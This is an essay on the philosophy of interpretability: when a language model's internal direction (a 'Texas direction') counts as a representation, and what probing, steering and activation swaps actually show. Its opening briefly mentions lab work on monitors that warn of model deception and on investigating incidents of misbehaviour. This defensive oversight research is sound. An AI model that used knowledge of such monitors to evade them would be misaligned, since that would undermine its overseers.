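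The large laboratories have become less committed to decomposing models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical value, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues). Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

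A team can put off a complete account because it is hard to get, even if one exists, so the new priorities don't imply that features are artefacts. But they do change what counts as success. A monitor that reliably warns of deception is valuable whether the pattern it detects is a variable the model computes with or only something that accompanies deception, as long as the pattern and the deception occur together in the cases that matter.

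## What makes an internal state a representation

Suppose researchers have ruled out artefacts of method, and the model does use a direction that is active on passages about Texas in its computation. Its activation could still be just a number that goes up when Texas is relevant. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed for it to represent Texas.

The philosopher William Ramsey objects to counting every internal state that affects the output as a representation. In *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2015), he warns against "explanatorily vacuous" notions of representation, and Yetman quotes his complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If causal relevance were enough, any network with a working middle layer would have representations, and the realist reading would be true but uninteresting.

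Ramsey had earlier set out what a better account must do, a requirement philosophers call the job description challenge. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) quotes it as requiring an explanation, in computational or physical terms, of "how the system employs representational structures", and of how a structure's content matters to what it does. A car's fuel gauge has a representational job because the driver consults it instead of looking in the tank. The fuel pump also affects how the car runs, but it doesn't stand for anything.

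Ramsey's main target is the "receptor notion", roughly the idea that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. *Representation Re-construed* defends that notion by restricting it to systems we construe as organisms. This defense would not help a realist about language models much, because whether the Texas direction represented anything would depend partly on how we chose to think of the model.

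### Why correlation is too cheap

Smoke carries information about fire, so a fire brigade can use smoke as a stand-in for fire when it decides whether to send an engine. Yetman uses this example to introduce mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once we know Y, and the mutual information I is H(X) minus H(X|Y). Suppose X is whether a lookout sees smoke on a given evening, Y is whether there is a fire, and each happens on 50 evenings out of 100. X is then as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(X) is 1 bit. If smoke appears on exactly the evenings with a fire, H(X|Y) is 0 and I is 1 bit. If it appears on 45 of the evenings with a fire and 5 of those without, H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits and I is about 0.53 bits. If smoke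 is equally common with and without fire, I is 0.

Mutual information is not enough for one thing to represent another, because almost everything has some mutual information with almost everything else. If it were enough, a person's heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight, as Baker, Lange and colleagues point out in *Use and usability* (2026). Mutual information is also symmetric, so fire would represent smoke as much as smoke represents fire.

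Spurious correlations are easier to find in large models. Landau and Keren describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows with the size of the model. Other researchers had reported that large models come to organise information in similar ways, but much of that similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for spurious correlation.

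Another difficulty is that processing cannot add information. The prompt about the state containing Dallas already determines that the state is Texas, so no activation computed from the prompt can carry more information about Texas than the prompt does. If information were all that mattered, the input text would be the best representation of Texas. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that the signals leaving the retina contain information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to reformat them before it can easily use that information. They therefore distinguish between states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. A linear probe tests for usable form, assuming that later layers can read what the probe can.

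Defining representation as correlation also makes misrepresentation impossible. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue written for interpretability researchers, gives the example of someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. The person's brain is in the same state as when they see a horse. If that state means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night", and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren trace to Jerry Fodor.

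Suppose that 50 of 100 passages are about Texas, 10 are about Oklahoma and 40 are about neither, and that the Texas direction is active only on the Texas and Oklahoma passages. Its mutual information with "about Texas" is 0.61 bits, but its mutual information with "about Texas or Oklahoma" is 0.97 bits, the highest value possible here. A researcher who assigned content by the highest mutual information would therefore treat every error as part of the content.

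### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three widely accepted philosophical conditions for representation into experiments. Harding considers a model that performs a task, with some measure of how good its outputs are, and splits it at some layer, so that the earlier layers produce an activation and the later layers turn it into an output. The activations at that layer represent a property of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech, if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could at least in principle misrepresent the property.

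A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property it predicts. The probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once we know the activations. So if the property has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it.

Use is harder to test, because we can't see how the later layers read the information. Harding's solution is to substitute probes for those layers, training many of a kind that the layers could plausibly resemble, such as linear ones. We then change an activation so that all of these probes predict the property with less confidence, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay about the same. If the output gets worse in the way we would expect, the model was using the information.

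When we remove information from a model to test whether it was using it, the predictions should change in the way we would expect, because they could get worse for other reasons. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural and the probabilities become 50% each, that is good evidence that the model was using this information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the prediction might also be worse, but the model is still treating the subject as singular, and we have probably disturbed its information about tense.

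The requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged would rule out the drawing model's giraffe latent, since steering with it also changes furriness and tail length. But the requirement might also count against genuine representations. For example, removing a model's representation of Texas would probably change what probes find about oil or the American South. Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate the condition, and suggests comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size, which makes the evidence for a representation a matter of degree.

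To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. This differs from having no representation of parts of speech, which would leave nothing to correct.

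### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman's account also starts from information and use but does without misrepresentation. On this account, an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z (here meaning a property or thing, not a direction) if four conditions hold:

- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
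- R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates the second condition with a map of Toronto. Someone who can choose a route by looking at the map can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk cannot, even though the map carries the same information and affects the milk. This condition answers Ramsey because it requires a state to have effects that fit what it carries information about.

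The fourth condition excludes irrelevant contents. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but the walker does nothing that relates to ink, so the map doesn't represent ink for the walker.

Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances, actual or hypothetical, wouldn't disrupt it. Yetman borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. We would need a new description of the muscles and nerves involved for each attempt, but saying that the squirrel represents where the feeder is covers all the attempts. Similarly, a Texas direction should support answers about capitals, cities and neighbouring states, however someone phrases the question.

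Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient but does not insist that each is necessary, so a state that fails one might still be a representation on other grounds.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding includes misrepresentation among the criteria for representation because we want representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. If you always line up an accurate map with north pointing south, you will reliably get lost, but it would be strange to say you don't have a map. A map that is accurate only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman therefore ties representation to robust behaviour, whether it succeeds or fails, and sees no need for an extra criterion about error.

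These examples show that success is a poor test of representation, but they are less convincing as a reason to leave out error. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and both maps can misrepresent. We can call the second map wrong about the side streets only because we already take it to be a map of Toronto.

Harding's test can also distinguish between possible contents that Yetman's conditions do not. Suppose that on the ten Oklahoma passages, the model gives Austin as the capital of the state in question. Yetman's conditions seem to hold if we take the direction's content to be Texas. But the direction also carries information about "Texas or Oklahoma", and we could describe the same behaviour as robustly related to that. Now suppose we lower the direction's activity on those passages and the model answers "Oklahoma City". We should expect this improvement if the direction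 had misrepresented Oklahoma as Texas. If its content were "Texas or Oklahoma", it would have been accurate on those passages, so there would have been no misrepresentation to correct.

The task determines what counts as an error here. If the task were to say whether a place is in the south-central United States, treating Oklahoma like Texas would not lead to a wrong answer, so it would not count as an error. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in which a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its response to the outlets is an error if the area's task is to recognise other people, but without a task we could just as well say that it represents "faces or face-like objects".

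Harding accepts this consequence and treats representation as relative to a task that the researcher specifies. Yetman objects that this makes representations less useful in explanations, because having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not just how they managed one trip. The objection seems right about explanation, but without the researcher's task, something else has to make a representation correct or incorrect.

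### Function as the source of content

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explain representation by a state's function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why ancestors with hearts survived. A stopped heart still has that function but fails to perform it. According to Landau and Keren, theories of this kind hold that a state represents whatever its function is to indicate or to enable the system to respond to. Misrepresentation is then a malfunction, or at least a failure to do what the state is for.

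This also explains how a state can be wrong most of the time. Baker and colleagues note that an animal may benefit from frequent false alarms about predators, since running from nothing does little harm and ignoring a real predator can be fatal. The alarm can still mean that a predator is near, even if there usually isn't one.

In a language model, training would take the place of evolution. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that interpretability researchers would have to find out what training optimised a direction to do, because observing when it is active is not enough. This would make it difficult to determine what a direction represents by examining only the finished model.

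The best-known objection to historical theories of representation is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history, so on a strictly historical theory none of his states represents anything. Similarly, suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models, yet on such a theory only the trained one would represent Texas.

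Shea's account makes this easier to accept. On his view, a state represents something if its correlation with that thing, or a correspondence between their structures, explains how the system succeeds at a task. The behaviour has to be robust, and evolution, learning or something similar must have stabilised it. Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but could acquire it, as Landau and Keren explain, once he began to learn from success and failure.

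A map represents streets by having a structure that corresponds to theirs. Llama 3.1 may represent the days of the week in the same way, since their order around a circle in the model matches their order in time. For the Texas direction, correlation seems more relevant. The direction's correlation with Texas helps explain why the model gets the capital right, while its activity on Oklahoma passages explains only mistakes. This is a reason to say that the direction represents Texas rather than "Texas or Oklahoma".

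A reader who commented on the dialogue proposed doing without functions and counting it as a mistake to take the cow for a horse if this leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. The commenter points out that people can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors' survival. The proposal has the advantage that we can test it on a finished model. But a language model's predictions are about text, so it is unclear whether a bad prediction is one that gets the world wrong or the text wrong.

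### Text or the world

Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for predicting text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the model's internal states are therefore correct to the extent that they help model the training data, regardless of whether they are true. The paper grants that a model might still build a representation of the world because that is the most efficient way to learn the data. It denies only that such a representation would be a belief.

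Suppose most writers wrongly place a small Oklahoma town in Texas. Pretraining would teach a model to activate the Texas direction at the town's name, because this helps predict what people write next. The direction misrepresents where the town is if its function is to track Texas, but it works properly if its function is to track what people write about as Texan.

Training rewards only prediction, but a direction in a model's activations could still have the function of tracking Texas, if that is how it contributes to prediction. Evolution likewise selected only for survival and reproduction, and we still say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, because that is how hearts contributed. But tracking Texas and tracking what people write about Texas help prediction almost equally, and in the few cases where they differ, pretraining favours the second. So pretraining alone does not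 seem to give the direction a definite content about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that later training can enable some language models' internal states to refer to the world. They argue this particularly for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The paper starts from an older thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols and never to the things the symbols are about, and a model trained only on text may seem to be in the same position. The paper doesn't claim that RLHF-trained models understand anything.

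Harding reads Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument as requiring a task that involves the world. For example, if raters check a map and mark down wrong answers about where the Oklahoma town is, training favours internal states that get its location right, regardless of what most writers say. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that training on images is necessary or sufficient for reference. On their view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to pictures would not be enough to show that it refers to the bridge.

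This seems to me the most promising way to explain how a model's internal states could be about the world, but it doesn't apply equally to all of them. Raters reward what they think is true or simply like, so their ratings wouldn't correct a mistake they share with most writers. Many directions probably come from pretraining and change little afterwards. Harding notes that it is also unclear how to combine stages of training with different objectives, or whether what a model picks up from its prompt counts as the relevant kind of learning.

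Some researchers whom Harding cites argue instead that a state gets its content from its role among the model's other states. The Texas direction might have its content partly because of its connections to Dallas, Austin and the idea of a U.S. state. Those connections could distinguish Texas from California without relying on raters, but they would still leave open what connects this network of internal states to the actual places.

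### The Texas direction under each account

Suppose now that the direction is active on the Texas passages and the ten Oklahoma ones, and that removing or swapping it changes which capital the model names. The accounts give these verdicts:

| Requirement | Does the Texas direction meet it? |
|---|---|
| Affects the output | Yes, but so do many states that represent nothing |
| Carries information about Texas | Yes, and more about "Texas or Oklahoma" |
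| Harding: the model uses the information | Yes, if removing it leaves other properties nearly unchanged |
| Harding: the state can misrepresent | Yes, if correcting it on Oklahoma passages improves the answers |
| Yetman: it enables robust behaviour related to Texas | Yes, if the effects hold across many phrasings and questions |
| Shea: its link with Texas explains success at a learned task | Probably, for the task of naming capitals |
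| Dretske and Millikan: its function is to indicate Texas | Unknown without evidence about what training selected it for |

The verdicts would differ more for other states. If a probe could read "Texas" from a direction that later layers don't use, that direction would carry information but meet none of the other requirements. The Texas direction in the model with accidental weights could meet Harding's and Yetman's conditions, but it would lack the kind of function Millikan describes.

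A realist can defend the claim that a model represents Texas on several accounts of representation, provided the evidence includes more than a good label and a single successful swap. It is a further question whether the content is the place itself or a pattern in what people write about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the questions that researchers should ask separately from where in the network the content is stored.

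None of these accounts is enough to show that the Texas direction is a concept. Baker and colleagues discuss experiments in which frogs reportedly tried to catch cardboard cutouts that had the shape and movement of worms, just as they would real worms. The brain state that drives this behaviour carries information about prey, and we can say it misrepresents the cardboard. But a frog could have such a state without being able to think about worms for any purpose other than catching them.

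## What it shows when changing a feature changes the output

On most accounts, a state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries, and the usual evidence of use comes from interventions. Realists argue that if a direction is active when the text concerns Texas, and changing the direction changes the model's answers in ways that fit Texas, then the model uses the direction as a representation of Texas. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) accept a cautious version of this argument, that we can be more confident of having found the right representation if steering has the expected effect. How much more confident we can be depends on the kind of intervention.

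### Four findings and three levels of claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. An associational question asks whether two things go together, such as taking a drug and recovering. An interventional question asks what happens, on average, if we give people the drug. A counterfactual question asks whether this particular patient, who took the drug and recovered, would have recovered without it. Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to interpretability and stress that evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Four common findings then support rather different claims:

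| Finding | Level | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read "Texas" from the activations | Association | The information is there in a simple form | Whether anything later in the model depends on it |
| Removing the direction impairs the task | Intervention | The task depends on something along the direction | Whether that is information about Texas, and whether unrelated tasks need it too |
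| Adding the direction pushes the output towards Texas | Intervention | The direction can control the output | Whether it does so when nobody is pushing |
| Swapping in the value from a California prompt gives "Sacramento" | Intervention | Later layers can respond to the new value as they would to a different state | Whether the model normally takes this route |

Removing a feature or swapping it for another most directly tests whether the model uses it. Swapping is usually better evidence than removal, because many changes can make an answer wrong, but far fewer can change it to a specific alternative, such as the capital of California.

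The claim that a model answered "Austin" on one occasion because it represented Texas is counterfactual. It seems easier to check than the claim about the patient because we can rerun the model on the same prompt with one activation changed, but we have to decide what to hold fixed. In the Dallas case, a shortcut operates alongside the route through Texas, so the model might still answer "Austin" without the Texas features, just as the patient might have recovered anyway. Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method establishes, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

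### Removing a direction

Amnesic probing was an early attempt to test whether a model uses the information that a probe can decode from it. As Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the direction carrying some property, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much worse the model did. If performance stays the same, the model did not need the information in that form, however accurate the probe was. But a drop in performance could still be a side effect of the removal, as in Harding's example of an edit that disturbs tense instead of number.

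Wang and colleagues found that, during the training of two small Pythia models, some properties stayed easy to decode while the models' predictions became relatively less sensitive to them. They measured how sensitive each model's prediction error was to changes along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and with probes for meaningless labels. For several properties, including part of speech, probe accuracy rose and then levelled off, while this relative sensitivity peaked early and then fell.

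A drop in performance on a task may also come from disrupting a part of the model that many tasks need. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for this problem in circuits, which are sets of model parts that researchers identify as responsible for a task. They used five small open models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of parts. They then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

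When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent, with typically 89% of the parts selected for an example belonging to the task's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. When the parts were single neurons, the difference was 29 points, but typically only 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. Circuits made of SAE latents, tested in one model, behaved much like those made of neurons.

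These figures come from one of two methods for scoring importance. The other method gave the same broad contrast but a quite different set of important parts. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the overlap of 0.56 between the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

Sharing parts between tasks doesn't by itself count against the realist view, since we would expect a model to use a concept of Texas for more than naming capitals. But a part needed for both addition and science questions probably doesn't represent anything as specific as Texas. If a part does represent a particular concept, removing it should do more damage to tasks that involve that concept than to tasks that don't.

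### What the Golden Gate demonstration leaves open

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature permanently turned up. The model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

In the demonstration, the model produced fluent text with correct details about one particular bridge, which the size of the disturbance alone would not explain. The later layers must therefore respond to this direction in a fairly specific way. The feature is also active on text and pictures of the bridge, so it is connected to the bridge in both the model's input and its output.

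But in the experiment behind the demonstration, researchers set the feature far beyond any value the model reaches on its own. A change that large can affect the output through a path the model never otherwise uses. Pushing a car in gear can turn its engine, which shows that the wheels and the engine are connected, but normally the engine turns the wheels. Joshi and colleagues add that a steering direction may mix several concepts, and that other directions may steer equally well. The giraffe latent in the imagined drawing model would also pass on both sides, although no later layer has a variable for giraffes.

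A more informative experiment would keep the feature within its normal range. If lowering it on ordinary passages about the bridge made the model lose track of which bridge they were about, but left it able to discuss other bridges, that would be better evidence that the model uses the feature than its constantly mentioning the bridge when the feature is set to ten times its usual strength.

### Swaps that open a dormant route

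Swapping avoids extreme values, at least in the simplest case, because the new value comes from a real run of the model. It can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate how with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output y:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₃ does all the work. h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h₂ is dormant: it would affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5:

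| What we swap in | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as swapping h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes anything. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this diagonal direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units. All of the difference comes from h₁, but the swap puts half of the change into h₂, which passes it to the output. The resulting state has h₂ = 2, which no input produces.

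Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks the position of the repeated name, and found no significant role for the MLP in one of the middle layers. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP anyway, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the output the researcher wants.

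Swapping the MLP's activation along the resulting direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, while swapping the entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%. After removing the component of the direction that has no connection to the rest of the model, the reduction was only 13.5%.

The same search worked much better in the residual stream. It found a direction that reduced the preference by 141%, reversing it on average, and the effect was still 128% after a similar correction. So the illusion can be detected, and some swaps still work after the correction.

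Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the dormant-route account. Makelov and colleagues themselves give an equivalent description, in which the MLP contains two directions whose effects normally cancel and the swap changes only one of them. A realist could then say that the model does represent the name's position in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would then contain such a cancelling pair.

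*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) addresses the more general question of how swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. It proves that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the diagonal direction contributes +4 to the output, h₃ contributes +4, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, contributes −4, which adds up to the full swap's effect of +4.

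DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one small model judging film reviews, a direction that DAS found just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran tests just before the output in fourteen models, and most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of the full swap. Even the successful direction in GPT-2 Small has some excess, giving 141% when swapping the full residual stream at that point gives 124%.

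Researchers can guard against this by always reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation too. This check would have exposed the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small. But it isn't sufficient, because in the three-unit network the misleading swap has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole hidden layer. The Texas swap is less vulnerable to the problem, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their features by the text that activated them and did not train them to produce "Sacramento".

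### Why a successful edit does not show where information is stored

Researchers also use interventions to argue that a model stores a piece of knowledge in a particular place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objected that a successful edit at the suspected place does not show that this is the only place the edit would work, or even the best one.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from an earlier finding that editing 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads can make it more truthful. Those heads were chosen because probes on them could best distinguish true answers from false ones. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much worse and often had no noticeable effect. Most people would have taken that as good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

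They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to questions that people often get wrong. Edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but edits to random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. For 5 of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the 5 had looked promising in the probe results.

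So the earlier comparison with random heads had mostly shown that one editing method suited some heads better than others. The result doesn't count equally against every intervention, however. Training can make an edit at almost any head produce truthful answers, because the training data show which answers are true. A swap that only moves values between two runs of the model doesn't have that information. The trained edit shows that the rest of the model can be controlled from a given head, but it doesn't show where the model normally keeps the information.

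### What happens when researchers change SAE latents

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the simplest latents, those that respond to a single word. Their expected effect is clear, since deleting the latent for a word should make the model less likely to predict that word. The researchers deleted such latents at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, and compared the results with deleting other latents that were about as active. In 178 of 208 layers, the word's score fell significantly more when they deleted its own latent.

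The effects were often small. Deleting the latent for a proper noun lowered the noun's score by 0.07 on average, which reduces its odds against any other word by about 7%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52. The experiment shows that these latents usually help predict their words, but calling them "necessary" is too strong if it suggests the model cannot predict the words without them.

The effect of deleting a latent also depended on the SAE. With one family of SAEs, the word stayed near its previous rank among the predictions at that layer in 96–98% of cases, apparently because other latents compensated. With another family, the word stayed near its previous rank in 62–71% of cases for two models and 91% for a third. The two families were trained on different language models, which could explain some of the difference, but Cho and colleagues also found differences between two kinds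 of SAE trained on the same models, using the same words. If a latent's causal role changes with the SAE, we can't simply attribute that role to the model.

It is obvious what effect to look for when changing a latent for a word, but not for many other latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish latents tied to particular content, such as a country, from latents that support an operation, such as copying whatever followed a phrase the last time it occurred. They looked for both kinds in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE.

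To find latents for operations, the researchers selected those that were active on nearly all examples of a task whose answers depend on information in the prompt. In one task, the prompt pairs arbitrary words with arbitrary labels, and the model has to supply the right label for a new list of words. Deleting nine latents from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while deleting nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. This comparison is much stronger evidence that the model uses the selected latents than the drop in accuracy alone would be. None of the latents selected for these tasks were also selected for facts about which country a city is in.

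Hoang and colleagues then deleted single latents in many contexts and tested whether the scores of possible next words changed in the same way each time. Only 25 of the 10,632 country latents with enough data had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, typically spread over several directions. For the operations, 3 of 239 latents had effects with a consistent direction, and most had no structure that the method could identify.

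The other latents may still represent something, since a representation that a model uses for many purposes should have varied effects. Copying "apple" and copying "car" should raise the scores of different words, even if the model performs the same operation. Deleting a latent for France may favour Japan in one sentence and Spanish in another. But the finding undermines the idea that we can predict from a label such as "France" what will happen when we change the latent. It also undermines the idea that one successful steering experiment shows that a latent has a stable role in the model.

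A latent can also predict a behaviour that it does little to cause. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models, using eight datasets. Given one wrong and one right answer, a classifier using SAE latents at the end of the prompt identified the wrong one about 72% of the time. Many predictive latents tracked incidental things, such as the wording of the prompt or the letter of the correct option. After screening these out, the researchers tested the remaining 55 latents by setting them to zero, setting them to their average or increasing them.

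Changing these latents in the text of the question or the options corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for randomly chosen active latents. But the changes did not improve accuracy overall, since they turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The latents may track something that accompanies errors, such as close competition between two options, rather than cause them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed only one latent at a time, so errors might still depend on groups of latents. A latent that cannot correct an answer may also still help to warn that the answer is likely to be wrong.

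## When arithmetic on activations counts as computing with concepts

Better interventions would not persuade some sceptics, who think we already know enough about language models to rule concepts out. They argue that a model only multiplies matrices and is trained only to predict the next token. Since neither amounts to working with concepts, they conclude that the model doesn't work with concepts, whatever happens when someone swaps Texas for California in its activations.

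*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) makes a version of this argument. It argues that a model has no beliefs and no intention to communicate, and "just models a distribution of token sequences". The paper accepts that models do more than search through stored text, so better evidence that they are not look-up tables would not rebut its argument.

### Only matrix multiplication

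Language models multiply matrices, but they also apply simple nonlinear steps between the multiplications. These steps are essential because multiplying by several matrices in a row gives the same result as multiplying by a single one, so without them a network would gain nothing from having 96 layers. The sceptic is therefore wrong to say that models only multiply matrices, taken literally, but could correctly say that they only do arithmetic.

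The inference from "it only does arithmetic" to "it has no concepts" is weak. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning the Redescription Fallacy. A critic who commits it describes a system's operations in low-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes that the system cannot be a good model of some cognitive capacity. The same reasoning would show that a pocket calculator doesn't add, because it only switches transistors, and that a brain doesn't plan, because it only moves ions across membranes.

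A process can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and the more detailed ones don't make the others false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training networks in many small steps. Someone can truthfully describe a training run as gradient descent, as a particular version of it called Adam, or as Adam with a particular step size.

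A sceptic might answer that the calculator adds only because people read its display as numbers. That may be right, but it is a claim about where content comes from, and the fact that the calculator only switches transistors doesn't support it. Someone who wants to deny that a model's states are about Texas also needs an argument about where content comes from, such as those about function and training in the accounts of representation.

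### Only next-token prediction

The premise about training is out of date for the models most people use, which developers train further by rewarding whole answers. But even in a model that has had only pretraining, the objective determines which outputs training rewards, but not how the model produces them. If the training text contains "37 + 48 =", the objective rewards "85". A model that memorised the sum would get the same reward as one that adds the digits and carries the one. We have to look inside the model to find out which method it uses.

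Training a model to predict the next token might even favour learning something like concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that this training can lead a model to abstractions like the ones people use, since people wrote the text it learns from. It adds that the model would be imitating people's simplified picture of the world rather than the world itself. This fits the earlier doubt about whether the Texas direction tracks Texas or what people write about Texas.

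"It predicts the next token" also explains very little about any particular output, since every possible continuation begins with some next token. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, points out that users want a joke or a piece of advice, and would not be satisfied with just any token. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), knowing that models predict the next token did not let the researchers foresee what pattern they would find in the models' answers, or why three differently trained models would diverge. That paper makes no claim about cognition, and a defender of the as-if reading can agree with all of this, because the label could explain little even if the model had no concepts.

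So both arguments fail, but the replies to them raise a problem. If arithmetic can also be a higher-level computation, we need a way to tell which higher-level descriptions are true. Otherwise the realist's claim that a model operates on concepts would be no better justified than a claim that it is playing chess.

### Stones and walls

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, under a natural definition of computing, almost everything computes almost anything. Under this definition, a system carries out a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that the physical steps match the computation's steps.

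A stone that warms through four temperatures in a morning can be matched to a program that goes through the states A, B, A, B. If the first and third temperatures are mapped to A and the second and fourth to B, the stone goes through the program's states in the right order. Searle's example was a wall, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would match the running of a word processor.

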